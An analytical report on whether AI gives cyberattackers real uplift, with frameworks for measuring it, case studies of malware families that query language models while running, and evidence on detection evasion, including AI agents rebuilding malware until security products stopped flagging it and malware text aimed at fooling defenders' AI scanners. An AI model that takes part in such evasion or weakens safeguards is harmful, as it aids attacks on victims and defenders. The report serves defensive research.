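# Separating new capability from speed, scale and flexibility in AI-assisted cyberattacks

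## What counts as uplift and how it is measured

In an AI-assisted cyberattack, the attacker uses an AI model for part of the work of attacking computer systems. The model is almost always a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate text, including computer code. Attackers use these models to draft fraudulent emails, research unfamiliar products, and write malware, which is harmful software that may, for example, steal files or lock them for ransom. Since 2025, some attackers have also let a model direct malware or an entire intrusion while it is running. Researchers and AI companies use the word "uplift" for the difference AI makes to what people, including attackers, can achieve. They do not all define it the same way, and showing that AI helped an attacker is much harder than showing that the attacker used it.

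In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team identified malware that requested commands from a language model hosted online and ran whatever came back. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, lists it as the first known malware to work this way; Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) calls it PROMPTSTEAL. The commands gathered documents and information about the infected machine. Attackers have long gathered both with ordinary scripts, whose instructions the author writes in advance.

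The security company Wiz looked at this malware and three similar cases, one of which turned out to be an academic project. According to Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI*, the attackers could have generated the code on their own systems beforehand, tested it and packed it into the malware. Instead, the malware requested the code from a model while running. The code came out differently each time and failed in a number of cases, partly because of the models' safety rules, and the requests probably left a record with the AI provider. Wiz considers whether the attackers used a live model to evade security software, but guesses that they did it for the novelty.

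An attack can use AI without benefiting from it, so labelling software as AI malware does little to establish uplift. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* defines its subject as malicious or offensive software whose core development or behaviour depends on generative AI. PROMPTSTEAL fits that definition, but so might a program that a model wrote in a minute and a competent criminal could have written in an afternoon. Measuring uplift requires a comparison with an attacker who does not use AI.

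### The comparison behind each gain

Uplift is the difference AI makes to what an attacker achieves, compared with the same attacker using the best tools available without it. Attackers without AI already have scanners, ready-made malware and their own scripts, so comparing a model against someone with none of these makes it look far more useful than it is. For malware that calls a model, the fair comparison is a scripted baseline, which is an ordinary program with fixed instructions that does the same job.

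One attack can show several gains at once, in any mixture, and each has its own arithmetic.

| Gain | Calculation | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| New capability | success rate with AI − success rate without it | attacker, task and time budget |
| Speed | time per task without AI ÷ time per task with it | task and standard of result |
| Scale | targets per operator-hour with AI ÷ targets per operator-hour without it | kind of target |
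| Operational flexibility | success rate of the AI-driven tool − success rate of the script | a set of systems for which nobody wrote the script |
| Evasion gain | detection rate without AI − detection rate with it | actions taken on the target |

"New capability" in the strict sense means success at something the attacker could not do before, so the success rate without AI must be at or near zero. Subtracting that rate from the rate with AI gives a number for any task, but a rise from 60% to 70% is an improvement at something the attacker could already do.

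The time budget matters just as much. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) notes that discovering a zero-day, a software flaw that its maker does not know about when attackers find or use it, can take months of expert research. Suppose a model cut those months to a day. If the expert has one week, the model raises the success rate from zero, which looks like new capability. If the expert has a year, they succeed with or without the model, and it only makes them faster. Both readings are correct, so a claim of uplift has to state the time budget before anyone can check it.

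Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind deal with this by looking at how much time, money and skill an attack takes. They think the main danger is that AI will reduce what is needed for stages that used to be slow, expensive or dependent on rare skill. They would measure this reduction by comparing the time a task takes with AI to the time it takes a human or a non-AI tool, and by the success rate, the expertise the user still needs and how easily the AI can repeat the task on other targets. They also separate "capability uplift", which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", an increase in scale and speed.

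Capability uplift of that sort may be new only to the attacker. A student who uses a model to break into a network that any professional could have entered has gained a capability, but has not added to the attacks that someone in the world can carry out. To show that a capability is new to everyone, a researcher has to compare the AI-assisted attacker with the best experts, given the best non-AI tools and plenty of time. The distinction matters to defenders because they have seen known attacks before, even if AI lets more people use them, but may have nothing ready for an attack that is new to everyone.

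Operational flexibility is the ability of a tool to choose or change its actions during an attack without its operator rewriting it. Scripts have a little of this, since an author can write one set of steps for Windows and another for Linux, so a test of flexibility has to use systems the script's author did not have in mind. Variation between runs is poor evidence of flexibility, because a language model's output commonly varies even when the request and the target are identical. To distinguish variation from adaptation, which is change caused by a difference in the target, a tester can run the tool repeatedly against copies of one machine and then against machines that differ. The tester can then check whether the changes follow the machines and whether more attempts succeed. By this test, the run-to-run differences that Wiz describes are variation, and if anything they made the malware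 less dependable.

Variation might help an attacker in one way, by evading detection, so evasion needs its own row in the table. Security software recognises malware either by what its code looks like (signature detection) or by what it does (behavioural detection). Code that reads differently every time may fail to match a stored signature. But varying the code doesn't change what the program does, such as copying every document on a machine to a stranger's server. The actions on the target must therefore stay the same when evasion is measured. If AI-driven malware sets off fewer alarms because it steals fewer files, the improvement doesn't come from varying the code, and a script could steal fewer files too.

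Many of the published numbers come from tests with no human attacker, such as capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges and cyber ranges. A CTF is a hacking exercise that the player solves by retrieving a planted piece of text. A cyber range is a simulated network on which a tester can safely try out a multi-step attack. In both settings the model usually works inside a scaffold, the software that supplies it with tools, memory and a sequence of steps, and a better scaffold can raise the score of an unchanged model. The scores measure what the model and its scaffold can do, rather than uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that a high score on a fixed set of test questions does not imply that the model's users will do better at real tasks. Testing whether they do requires randomly assigning people to work with or without AI, as in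 RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a trial with 157 participants.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, two equally skilled attackers each have 100 machines to break into, of which 80 have a standard set-up and 20 have an unusual one. One attacker uses a script written for the standard machines. The other uses a tool that consults a language model as it runs.

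| | Script | Model-driven tool |
|---|---|---|
| Successes on 80 standard machines | 56 | 56 |
| Successes on 20 unusual machines | 2 | 8 |
| Machines on which security software detects the attack | 40 | 40 |
| Operator-hours | 10 | 2 |
| Successes per operator-hour | 5.8 | 32 |

Successes per hour rise from 5.8 to 32, about 5.5 times. A news report could fairly announce that AI had made the attacker more than five times as productive, and the reader would learn very little about why. Successes per hour are successes divided by hours, so the ratio splits into two factors:

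32 ÷ 5.8 = (10 ÷ 2) × (64 ÷ 58) = 5 × 1.10 ≈ 5.5

The factor of 5 reflects time saved, and the factor of 1.10 reflects flexibility. Both tools succeed on 70% of standard machines, so all six extra successes come from the unusual machines, where the success rate rises from 10% to 40%. Evasion contributes nothing, because security software catches each attacker on 40 machines out of 100, assuming that both do the same things once inside. There is also no new capability in the strict sense, because the script already got into two of the unusual machines.

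The flexibility factor is small only because unusual machines make up just a fifth of the list. At the same success rates, an attacker who faced only unusual machines would get into 40 for every 10 the script got into, a factor of 4. A tool's flexibility can therefore help a lot against some victims and very little against others, and an average over all targets hides this difference.

The flexibility gain can also disappear with no change to the AI. If the first attacker spends three more hours rewriting the script for the unusual machines, and the new version gets into 8 of them, the comparison becomes 64 successes in 13 hours against 64 in 2. The ratio rises to 6.5, and all of the gain is now time saved. Much of what looks like flexibility may likewise be time the operator saves on rewriting. A study should state whether its comparison allows this rewriting, and whether it counts the time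 spent building the model-driven tool, which the 2 hours here exclude.

The gap between 8 out of 20 and 2 out of 20 could also be due to chance. If the two tools were equally good, a gap at least that wide would still occur about 6 times in 100, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of 1 in 200 for novel claims about the effects of AI. By that standard, the result is only a promising hint of the invented tool's flexibility.

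### What others mean by "uplift"

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, investigates people who misuse them. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) defines uplift as the boost in capability from AI, or "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI". The company's investigators assess uplift by speed, scale and depth. The definition rightly uses the absence of AI as the baseline, but it compares harm, which depends on the victim as well as the attacker. The same intrusion, done in the same number of hours, does more damage at an airline than at a corner shop.

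A deeper difficulty is that nobody can observe the same criminals attacking the same victims without AI. Investigators have to estimate what would have happened, for instance when they judge that some of these campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. They know the field and may well be right, but this is still an estimate. The three headings also don't match the distinctions drawn above. Anthropic describes attackers who used AI to adjust easily to unfamiliar systems, and one whose AI agents rebuilt malware after security products had flagged it. The first is a claim about flexibility and the second is about evasion, and either could go under speed or depth.

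*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) uses "uplift" in two senses. The first is improvement over an earlier model. The paper reports a "7.5% performance uplift" over Nova 1.0 Pro on 40 CTF challenges from the Cybench benchmark. If the figure is in percentage points, the new model solved three more challenges. The improvement was mostly on the easy ones. The second sense comes from Amazon's safety policy, where uplift means help beyond what public tools and research already offer. The paper concludes that the new model gives no "material capability uplift" of this kind that would let moderately skilled people find and exploit new, high-value flaws. However, the policy does not specify how much help is "material", as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes. The 7.5% figure therefore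 does not measure how much the model helps attackers.

Other organisations also differ in how they use "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines* finds that OpenAI uses the term, when it uses it at all, for changes from one model version to the next, while a RAND paper applies it to any improvement in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK's AI Security Institute has reserved "uplift studies" for work on how bad actors might use AI to do real harm. *Principles and Guidelines* avoids the word where it can because "uplift" implies an improvement, and prefers "treatment effect", which can be zero or negative. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which reports interviews with 16 experts who had run or were running uplift studies, also calls the term a misnomer, because some trials find that access to AI does not improve people's performance.

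*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates risk from AI-assisted attacks for the research group SaferAI. It offers a more useful refinement, splitting uplift into efficacy (a higher chance that an attack succeeds), volume (more attacks) and target (the ability to go after larger, more valuable or better-defended victims). Target uplift is easy to miss with a fixed list of machines like the one in the invented example, because an attacker with better tools may choose targets outside the list, and the success rate could even fall while the damage grew.

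Murray and colleagues measure uplift against a baseline of little or no AI use, while Amazon's policy measures it against publicly available tools, which now include AI. Paskov and colleagues list shifting baselines among the field's main problems, and the baseline for cyberattacks shifts quickly. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI of April 2026 made offensive skills much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had. A new model's uplift over a no-AI baseline includes everything earlier models already provided, while its uplift over public tools includes only what the new model adds. A developer can therefore correctly report that a release adds almost nothing beyond public tools, even in a year when attackers as a group have gained a great deal.

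## Malware samples that call a language model

A malware sample is a copy of a harmful program, often one uploaded to a website that checks suspicious files. Analysts study it by reading its code or running it on an isolated machine. If the program sends requests to a language model, they can often see what each request contains and what the program does with the reply. They can then judge whether an ordinary script could do the same, and whether the model receives any information that would let it adapt to the target.

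### Google's five families

In November 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported "a new operational phase of AI abuse", in which attackers use malware that changes its behaviour as it runs. The report listed five malware families, each a group of samples built from the same code. Google had seen FRUITSHELL, PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT in real operations, and it classed PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTLOCK as experimental.

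The malware on the list involves AI in quite different ways. FRUITSHELL gives an attacker remote control of a machine, which requires no AI, and Google does not describe it as calling a model. It contains text meant to mislead defenders' AI-based security products when they inspect it.

PROMPTLOCK is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. While it runs, a language model writes the scripts that search the disk, copy files out and encrypt them. According to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*, researchers at New York University's engineering school built it as a proof of concept. The security company ESET found it and at first mistook it for an active threat. Google's report correctly calls it a proof of concept but lists it among the malware Google detected in 2025, so a count of criminal families based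 on that list would wrongly include it. Ordinary ransomware already does all three jobs with fixed code. The prototype shows that a model can do them too, but we learn little from it about what a criminal would gain by using a model instead.

PROMPTFLUX seems to come from an unidentified attacker. It is a dropper, a program that installs other software, in this case a decoy that hides what the malware is doing. Its author wanted Google's Gemini model to rewrite the malware's code repeatedly to evade signature detection, and one version was meant to do this every hour. In the samples Google examined, some features were unfinished and the author had switched off the function that would have updated the malware. Google concluded that PROMPTFLUX could not yet compromise a victim's network or device. Attackers already have ordinary software that disguises code automatically, so even a finished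 version would improve evasion only if it did this better.

That leaves PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT as the only two of the five that both called a model and turned up in real operations.

### What the model is told about the target

APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. The malware posed as an image generator and, while the victim typed descriptions of pictures, sent requests in the background to an open model hosted online by Hugging Face. Google Threat Intelligence Group published two of these requests, one for collecting system details and one for copying documents. The malware then sent what it had collected to the attackers.

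The malware's author wrote both requests in advance, and they are the same on every machine. They contain nothing about the victim's files or software, so the differences Wiz found between runs cannot be a response to the target.

Google's analysis of PROMPTSTEAL describes only requests that the malware's author had fixed in advance. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* instead reported that hackers could interact with the malware through prompts, much as people do with a chatbot. If so, an operator could type new instructions into it on a victim's machine, which would make it a flexible tool.

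HONESTCUE, which Google Threat Intelligence Group described in February 2026, also relies on fixed requests. The model writes a short piece of code that downloads and starts other malware, a routine job that a fixed script can easily do. Google believes the author wanted to evade detection, since the code comes from a model and runs in memory without being saved to disk. The samples had many small differences and were all uploaded from a single account, which suggested one person or a small group still testing an idea. Google's May 2026 report describes HONESTCUE as rewriting itself, but earlier reports attribute that behavior to PROMPTFLUX, and the February report has the detailed analysis of HONESTCUE.

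PROMPTSPY, first identified by ESET, is a backdoor for Android phones, a program that gives an attacker continuing access. Early reports said it used Gemini only to keep itself in the phone's list of recent apps, but in May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that the design was broader. The malware sends Gemini a goal and a description of the phone's screen, including where each button is. Gemini replies with an action, such as a tap or a swipe, and a position on the screen, and the malware carries it out. Because the goal is supplied separately from the rest of the request, Google thinks the author meant to use the same mechanism for many tasks.

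PROMPTSPY's model output can change with the target phone. Menus and buttons vary between phone makers and Android versions, so a script that taps a fixed position will miss if the button has moved. A programmer can prepare a script for many known screens, but a tool that receives the actual layout may also work on screens nobody prepared for. PROMPTSPY is therefore designed for operational flexibility, though Google's account includes no test comparing it with a script on unfamiliar phones.

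PROMPTSPY can also fairly be compared with a human operator. Its infrastructure includes a server for remote screen sharing, and Google says that conventional Android backdoors rely heavily on a human operator. A person watching the screen can already cope with an unfamiliar menu, so the model adds scale, because one operator could handle more phones in an hour. Since the same feature adds flexibility when the comparison is with a script, any claim about what the model adds to PROMPTSPY needs a stated baseline.

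QUIETVAULT is harder to classify. It steals the credentials that programmers use to reach their code, then uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to look for other secrets. These tools can examine the files on that particular computer, so QUIETVAULT passes the first test for adaptation. But ordinary programs can also search a disk for likely passwords or keys. The model's contribution would be any secrets it found that a good search program would have missed, and Google Threat Intelligence Group reports no figure for that.

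### Choosing the next action from a list

In September 2026 the security company Cisco Talos published an analysis of CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program designed to steal passwords and cryptocurrency. Malware of this sort normally receives the attacker's instructions through a command-and-control server. CLOSEDQUORUM instead queries up to four commercial models, from DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google (Fetterman, 2026, *The Closed Quorum*). Each reply counts as a vote on what to do next, and the malware carries out the action with the most votes. Talos knows of no earlier public example on Windows.

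*Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (Markovic, 2026) describes the models as picking from a fixed menu: steal data, inject code into another program, or keep the malware on the machine. Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) adds a fourth option, moving on, but the sample contained no working code for it. A script could carry out the three working actions in a set order. The models' votes would improve on that only if a different choice worked better on some machines and the models had enough information to tell which ones.

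Fetterman argues that the program matters for a different reason. AI has so far mostly made human operators faster and more productive, he says, while CLOSEDQUORUM moves a whole phase of the attack from the operator to the system. He calls this "effort displacement" and treats it as a third dimension alongside speed and scale. An attacker's attention and working hours would no longer limit the number of victims.

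That would be an advantage in scale over an attacker who types every command, because the operator would spend almost no time on each target. But plenty of malware without AI needs no operator either. The WannaCry worm of 2017, for example, spread from computer to computer by itself. CLOSEDQUORUM saves almost no labour compared with a fully automatic password stealer, so any gain would have to come from better decisions.

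Nobody has published evidence that the voting leads to better decisions. Talos confirmed how the voting works by reading the code, but the publicly distributed version contained dummy access keys, so its analysts never saw the whole system run. They also could not confirm that anyone had used it on a real victim.

The table covers the six families that call a model and appear to come from attackers.

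| Family | Job given to the model | Could a fixed script do it? | What the model receives about the target | Gain the sample demonstrates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Write commands that collect documents and system details | Yes | Nothing | None; output varies between runs |
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrite the malware's own code | Yes, with existing tools | Nothing reported | None; an unfinished attempt at evasion |
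| HONESTCUE | Write code that fetches and starts other malware | Yes | Nothing | None; an attempt at evasion |
| QUIETVAULT | Search the machine for more secrets | To a large extent | Access to files on the machine | Possible flexibility, unmeasured |
| PROMPTSPY | Choose taps and swipes on a phone | Only on screens prepared for | Layout of the current screen | Flexibility by design, unmeasured |
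| CLOSEDQUORUM | Choose the next action from a short menu | Yes, in a set order | Not observed in a complete run | Unattended operation by design, as with many scripts |

### What calling a model costs the attacker

Malware that calls a language model needs a working connection, an account and a company willing to keep serving it, whereas a script carries its instructions with it. *AI Autopsy* (O’Flaherty, 2025) quotes David Sancho, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, who considers the design weak for this reason. He pointed out that Google had already disabled the access keys, so new infections would not work, and that the same would happen to later malware.

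The point holds for PROMPTFLUX, which depended on Google's own service, but less well for PROMPTSTEAL, which used a different company's model and probably stolen keys. Later malware also seems designed to cope with losing access to a model. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that PROMPTSPY's operators could replace its Gemini keys remotely, without reinstalling the malware. CLOSEDQUORUM can keep working if one provider stops responding, and QUIETVAULT uses the victim's own AI tools, although this requires a victim who has them. Attackers can therefore reduce the damage from revoked keys, but only by adding parts that an ordinary script doesn't need.

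Malware that ran a model on the victim's computer would not need an outside service. Recorded Future found no confirmed case of malware that brought its own model and ran it there, but researchers have shown that it is possible in principle. CleverHans describes a laboratory prototype of a worm whose language model fits on a single graphics processor and which uses the computing power of the machines it takes over. Later malware may therefore not depend on a commercial provider, as the samples found so far do.

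Wiz found that generated code sometimes failed, which is a serious problem for a program like PROMPTSTEAL that runs whatever it receives. Small failure rates add up when a task takes several steps. If an attack needs five usable replies in a row and each has a 95% chance of being usable, the whole sequence works only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), even if nothing else goes wrong. A script can fail too, but its author can find the errors in advance and fix them once for every victim with the same set-up.

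Malware developers can limit bad replies by giving the model less freedom. PROMPTSPY requires the model to answer in a strict format and includes rules against made-up answers. CLOSEDQUORUM accepts only items on its menu and, if all the models fail, waits and tries again. These restrictions also reduce flexibility, which is the main reason to call a model during an attack. Malware with only three permitted actions is unlikely to do anything disastrous or anything its developer did not anticipate.

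Models may also refuse requests. Fetterman, quoted by Decipher, lists refusals among CLOSEDQUORUM's weaknesses, along with rate limits, malformed replies and reliance on commercial services. How much refusals matter depends on the task. Google Threat Intelligence Group noted that HONESTCUE's requests would not look malicious to someone who did not know their purpose, since many legitimate programs download files. Billy Leonard, a technical lead in the group, raised a different concern about PROMPTSTEAL, telling Axios that Google can add safeguards to Gemini, but people who download an open model might be able to weaken its existing safeguards.

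Finally, the calls make the malware easier to find. Google's team discovered PROMPTFLUX by looking for code that contacted Gemini among files uploaded to VirusTotal, a site that checks files with many antivirus scanners. Talos built a research tool, CAIRN, around the same idea. It looks for traces such as stored instructions to a model and the addresses of AI services (Fetterman, 2026, *Introducing CAIRN*). Sancho adds that a request to Gemini would stand out on a company network where nobody uses it. But the request may well blend in if everybody there uses Gemini.

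### The dispute over the "new operational phase"

Google's November 2025 announcement drew some dramatic reactions. Woollacott's *Google says you shouldn't worry about AI malware* quotes Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at Exabeam, who called it "a science fiction film that has come to life" and thought that signature detection might struggle with malware that kept changing.

Several other researchers thought the samples were poor. Tony Gee, a consultant at 3B Data Security, told O'Flaherty that the discoveries were "pretty minor". He relied partly on a post about PROMPTFLUX by Marcus Hutchins, a malware researcher. In Gee's account of the post, the malware contains no method of evading antivirus software and only prompts Gemini for one, but Gemini cannot supply one. Gee concluded that PROMPTFLUX does not work.

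The conclusion agrees with Google's own finding about the samples it had, but the argument is weaker as a forecast. PROMPTFLUX was set up to use the newest stable version of its Gemini model, so the replies could have improved without any work by the malware's author. They could also have become less useful to the attacker, because Google says it used the case to strengthen the model's refusals. The November samples don't show which effect would have been larger.

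The critics also said that the malware was easy to catch. Martin Kraemer of KnowBe4, a security training company, told O'Flaherty that more than a third of leading scanners on VirusTotal detected PROMPTLOCK and more than half detected QUIETVAULT. This is weak evidence of easy detection, because if only slightly more than a third of scanners flag a file, most have missed it. More importantly, the figures have no baseline from similar programs that do not use AI. Sancho made the more relevant comparison, saying that these strains were not particularly harder to detect than other malware, but he gave no numbers.

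Google's own claims were more cautious than the headline phrase. The report called the new malware "nascent" and some of its methods experimental. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, told O’Flaherty that most of it was experimental but that it was "a step forward from hypothetical". He expected it to become practical soon. Leonard told Axios that this did not mean disaster was imminent.

Google and its critics disagree less than it seems. Google was right that attackers had used malware that called a model in a live operation, and none of the critics O'Flaherty quotes denies it. The critics have the better case on whether those attackers gained anything from the model. The report's boldest claim was that tools now alter their behaviour while running. PROMPTSTEAL carried out fixed tasks using commands that could change. PROMPTFLUX was meant to change its code but could not yet do so.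 QUIETVAULT comes closest to supporting the claim, but the report includes very little about how well its AI search worked.

Three months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that it had not yet seen government-backed hackers achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". It repeated that the experimental malware was an early sign of what might come. PROMPTSPY has since given that prediction some support, because it uses a model for a task that scripts handle poorly. It is still far less capable than the malware described in some news stories. Candid Wüest, a security researcher whose 2025 Black Hat Europe talk is the basis of xorlab's *From Vibe Hacking to Agentic Threats*, said that malware able to adapt to every environment and bypass every defence did not yet exist.

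Hutchins had not changed his view by spring 2026 either. Scholes (2026) argues that AI-generated malware is real but detectable, and that unskilled attackers who use AI get poor results. The post, *AI malware: The claims are getting wilder*, was written for the security company Expel and is based on conversations with Hutchins and a colleague. Its argument is mostly about malware that a model helped to write. Such malware, including the Russian-linked families CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM with their AI-written filler code, need not contact a model during the attack, so it can avoid the drawbacks described above.

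### Who used it, how often and with what result

Taking a program apart reveals what it was built to do, but not who ran it. PROMPTFLUX's file names suggested to Google that the author was after money, but the company could not link the malware to a known group. Talos connected CLOSEDQUORUM's developer to posts about credit-card fraud on criminal forums but, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026), could not determine who had made the program. Analysts know more about PROMPTSTEAL because Ukraine's emergency response team was investigating actual attacks and had evidence beyond the file itself.

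The number of samples is an equally poor guide to the number of attacks. One author may upload dozens of versions to see which ones scanners catch, as PROMPTFLUX's author seems to have done, while malware used against thousands of people may never be uploaded to a public site. SecurityWeek reports that some uploads come from organisations testing their own defences with known AI malware, and that others are ordinary malware that uses the name of an AI product as bait. Unit 42, a threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, looked for 405 AI-linked samples on its customers' computers and found 12.

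Definitions also affect the count. CAIRN searches for malware that uses AI, attacks AI systems or steals access to them. It sorts matches into three levels, the lowest of which means only that a file contains AI-related text. CAIRN can do this quickly and safely because it doesn't download or run the file, but for the same reason a match at the lowest level is only grounds to investigate, not evidence that the model did anything useful.

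All of these counts are small. Fetterman reviewed the field about a year after PROMPTSTEAL became known and found roughly nine named families, including some research prototypes. He had expected a boom, according to TechSpot's report of his interview with Wired. He found about 20 more examples through his work on CAIRN. In October 2026 Talos added another. *NIK C2* (Raghuprasad, 2026) describes it as an AI-integrated command-and-control system seen "in the wild", that is, outside a laboratory.

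Google labels PROMPTSTEAL "observed in operations", which means that somebody used the malware in a real attack, but not that the attack succeeded. Google doesn't report how many machines were infected, what share of requests produced working commands or how many documents the attackers obtained. It does report that newer samples had added disguises and a different way of communicating with the attackers. APT28 evidently thought the program was worth developing further, perhaps because the language model was useful, or perhaps because the rest of the program stole documents well enough without it.

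## Evidence on whether AI helps malware avoid detection

Several of the malware authors described above seem to have used a language model mainly to get past security software. How much a model can help depends on how the software recognises malware and how well attackers could already evade it.

The simplest signature a scanner can look for is a hash, a short string of characters computed from the whole file. If the malware's author changes one character, the hash changes completely and no longer matches the stored one. Security companies therefore also write signatures for stretches of code that tend to stay the same from version to version. These signatures still work after small edits but may fail after a thorough rewrite.

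Rewriting the code makes much less difference to behavioural detection, which monitors what a program does as it runs. This can happen on the user's computer or in a sandbox, an isolated machine for safely opening suspicious files. Unit 42 has similarly argued that the techniques for breaking into a computer depend on that computer's technology, not the attacker's. Behavioural detection can also be wrong, partly because legitimate programs do some of the same things as malware. For example, a backup program reads every document on a machine.

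Viruses that automatically changed their appearance with each copy were circulating by the early 1990s, long before language models existed. The fair baseline for AI-rewritten malware is therefore malware disguised by ordinary software, a practice known as conventional obfuscation. In a hypothetical example, a scanner catches 90% of unaltered copies of a program, 60% of copies disguised with ordinary tools and 57% of copies rewritten by a model. Detection of the rewritten copies is 33 percentage points lower than detection of the unaltered ones, but only 3 points lower than the attacker could have achieved without AI.

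### Unit 42's 405 samples

The main evidence against an evasion gain comes from Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), the study mentioned earlier. It collected 405 AI-linked samples from VirusTotal, published research and Palo Alto Networks' own sandbox, and found only 12 of them on customers' computers. A separate search found 15 to 20 of the samples in data that the company's products had forwarded for analysis. Unit 42 says that about 97% of the samples exist only in sandboxes and on VirusTotal.

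Most of those files were unlikely to hurt anyone. The largest group were demonstrations of a technique, including ransomware that demanded payment to an address from which nobody could withdraw the money. All 12 files found on customers' computers set off alerts, and Unit 42 reports that the company's products blocked every attempt to deliver a sample to a customer. It concludes that the AI component "does not evade detection", because AI changes how people write the code, not how it runs.

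The 12 files have very different connections to AI.

| Malware | Files | Connection to AI |
|---|---|---|
| FunkSec ransomware | 8 | Several researchers think a model helped write it |
| Recipe Lister, a fake app | 1 | Posed as an AI application |
| Oyster backdoor | 1 | Unit 42 links this kind of delivery code to AI tools |
| Rhadamanthys password stealer | 1 | Arrived at the end of an AI-assisted infection chain |
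| Fake part of a Chinese security product | 1 | Spread alongside AI-branded bait |

(The study's text counts seven FunkSec files, but its list has eight, which is the number that brings the total to 12.)

Unit 42 does not describe any of the 12 as calling a model while running. Its statement that AI does not change how code runs is reasonable for FunkSec, but it can't be true of a program like PROMPTSPY, in which the model chooses the next action. The study came out in August 2026, but its records from customers' computers cover December 2024 to June 2025, before malware that calls a model was publicly known (PROMPTSTEAL came to light in July 2025). Any of the 405 files that attackers or researchers created after June 2025 could not have appeared in those records, which would inflate the 97%. Unit 42 doesn't say how many such files there were.

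Twelve alerts from 12 files is also weaker evidence of reliable detection than it seems. The files come from only five malware families, since eight are versions of the same ransomware. If we count each family as one independent test, a product that misses one malicious file in five would still get a perfect score about a third of the time (0.8⁵). If all 12 files were independent tests, it would do so about 7% of the time (0.8¹²).

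A more basic problem is that Unit 42 searched for the files by their hashes. That search would miss malware that rewrote itself on each victim's computer, because each copy would have a new hash.

A vendor's telemetry, the data that its products send back from customers' machines, cannot count malware that nobody has recognised as malicious. A file entered the study's collection only after a sandbox flagged it, a researcher noticed it or someone uploaded it. That makes the study partly circular, but Unit 42 did check separately whether a listed file had been present and whether it had set off an alert. This could have revealed listed files that had run without an alert, but Unit 42 found none.

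Palo Alto Networks sells the products that detected the malware, and the study recommends them to readers, which is a reason for caution. But a security company could also make money by reporting that AI malware evades every product its customers already own.

One of the 12 files, Recipe Lister, got past a layer of detection at first, but AI doesn't seem to have been the reason. The scanner initially didn't flag the file because it carried a valid-looking digital signature, which is supposed to show who published a program. (This is unrelated to the signatures that scanners use to recognise malware.) Other clues then exposed it, including a publisher that the affected organisations rarely dealt with, and the sandbox result led to the block. By then the file had turned up at more than 50 organisations. The AI theme may have persuaded people to download it, but a false signature works just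 as well on a program with no connection to AI.

Unit 42's study gives fairly good evidence that ordinary security products can detect at least some AI-written malware. It doesn't measure whether AI makes malware harder to detect, because it reports one detection rate, for 12 files, and none for similar malware made without AI.

SecurityWeek's *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* interprets the study as showing that AI helps attackers build and vary their tools faster but doesn't make the tools harder to catch. The evidence for faster development is also thin. Unit 42 thinks that seven builds of FunkSec in six days suggest AI assistance. But a programmer can change one line and produce a new build in minutes, so we can't infer much from the number of builds unless we know how much changed between them.

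### AI-written filler code

The Russian-linked malware families CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, which attackers have used against Ukrainian organisations, are a better example of AI being used specifically for evasion. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, both contain large amounts of AI-written filler code, which probably serves to hide the malicious code.

The model also left comments in CANFAIL explaining that certain blocks of code were not used. Google takes these comments as a sign that the attackers had asked for filler. The comments also help analysts considerably. LONGSTREAM's filler looks like routine administration and includes 32 checks of the computer's daylight saving setting.

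Filler code is an old idea, and ordinary software can generate it. A model's filler might look more like code a person would write for a legitimate purpose, which could confuse a scanner or a hurried analyst more than random code would. Testing this would require detection rates with and without the filler, and Google gives none for either family. It lists both with PROMPTFLUX, which was still unfinished, in a table of malware with AI-enabled obfuscation, and says that such efforts are "often experimental". The table shows what the attackers were trying to do, but not whether they succeeded. The filler also does not remove the malicious actions that a behavioural detection product looks for.

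### An espionage group that rebuilt its tools

The strongest evidence that AI can help malware avoid detection comes from attackers' own use of it. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that GTG-20006, a group it links to Russian state espionage, had used AI agents to rebuild its malware when security products flagged it. The group designed the agents to keep rebuilding the malware until the products stopped flagging it, and then prepared the rebuilt tools for real operations. Anthropic does not say how long this went on, but the cyber cases in its report run from December 2025 to August 2026.

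Espionage groups used to build their own tools, use them until defenders had signatures for them, and then start again, so each new signature took up the attackers' time and work. Anthropic's main inference is that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders", because a capable group can now replace a tool faster than defenders can develop and deploy a new way to detect it. Anthropic adds "at least in theory", and elsewhere limits the concern to defenders who rely on "static detections alone", meaning detection that examines a file without running it.

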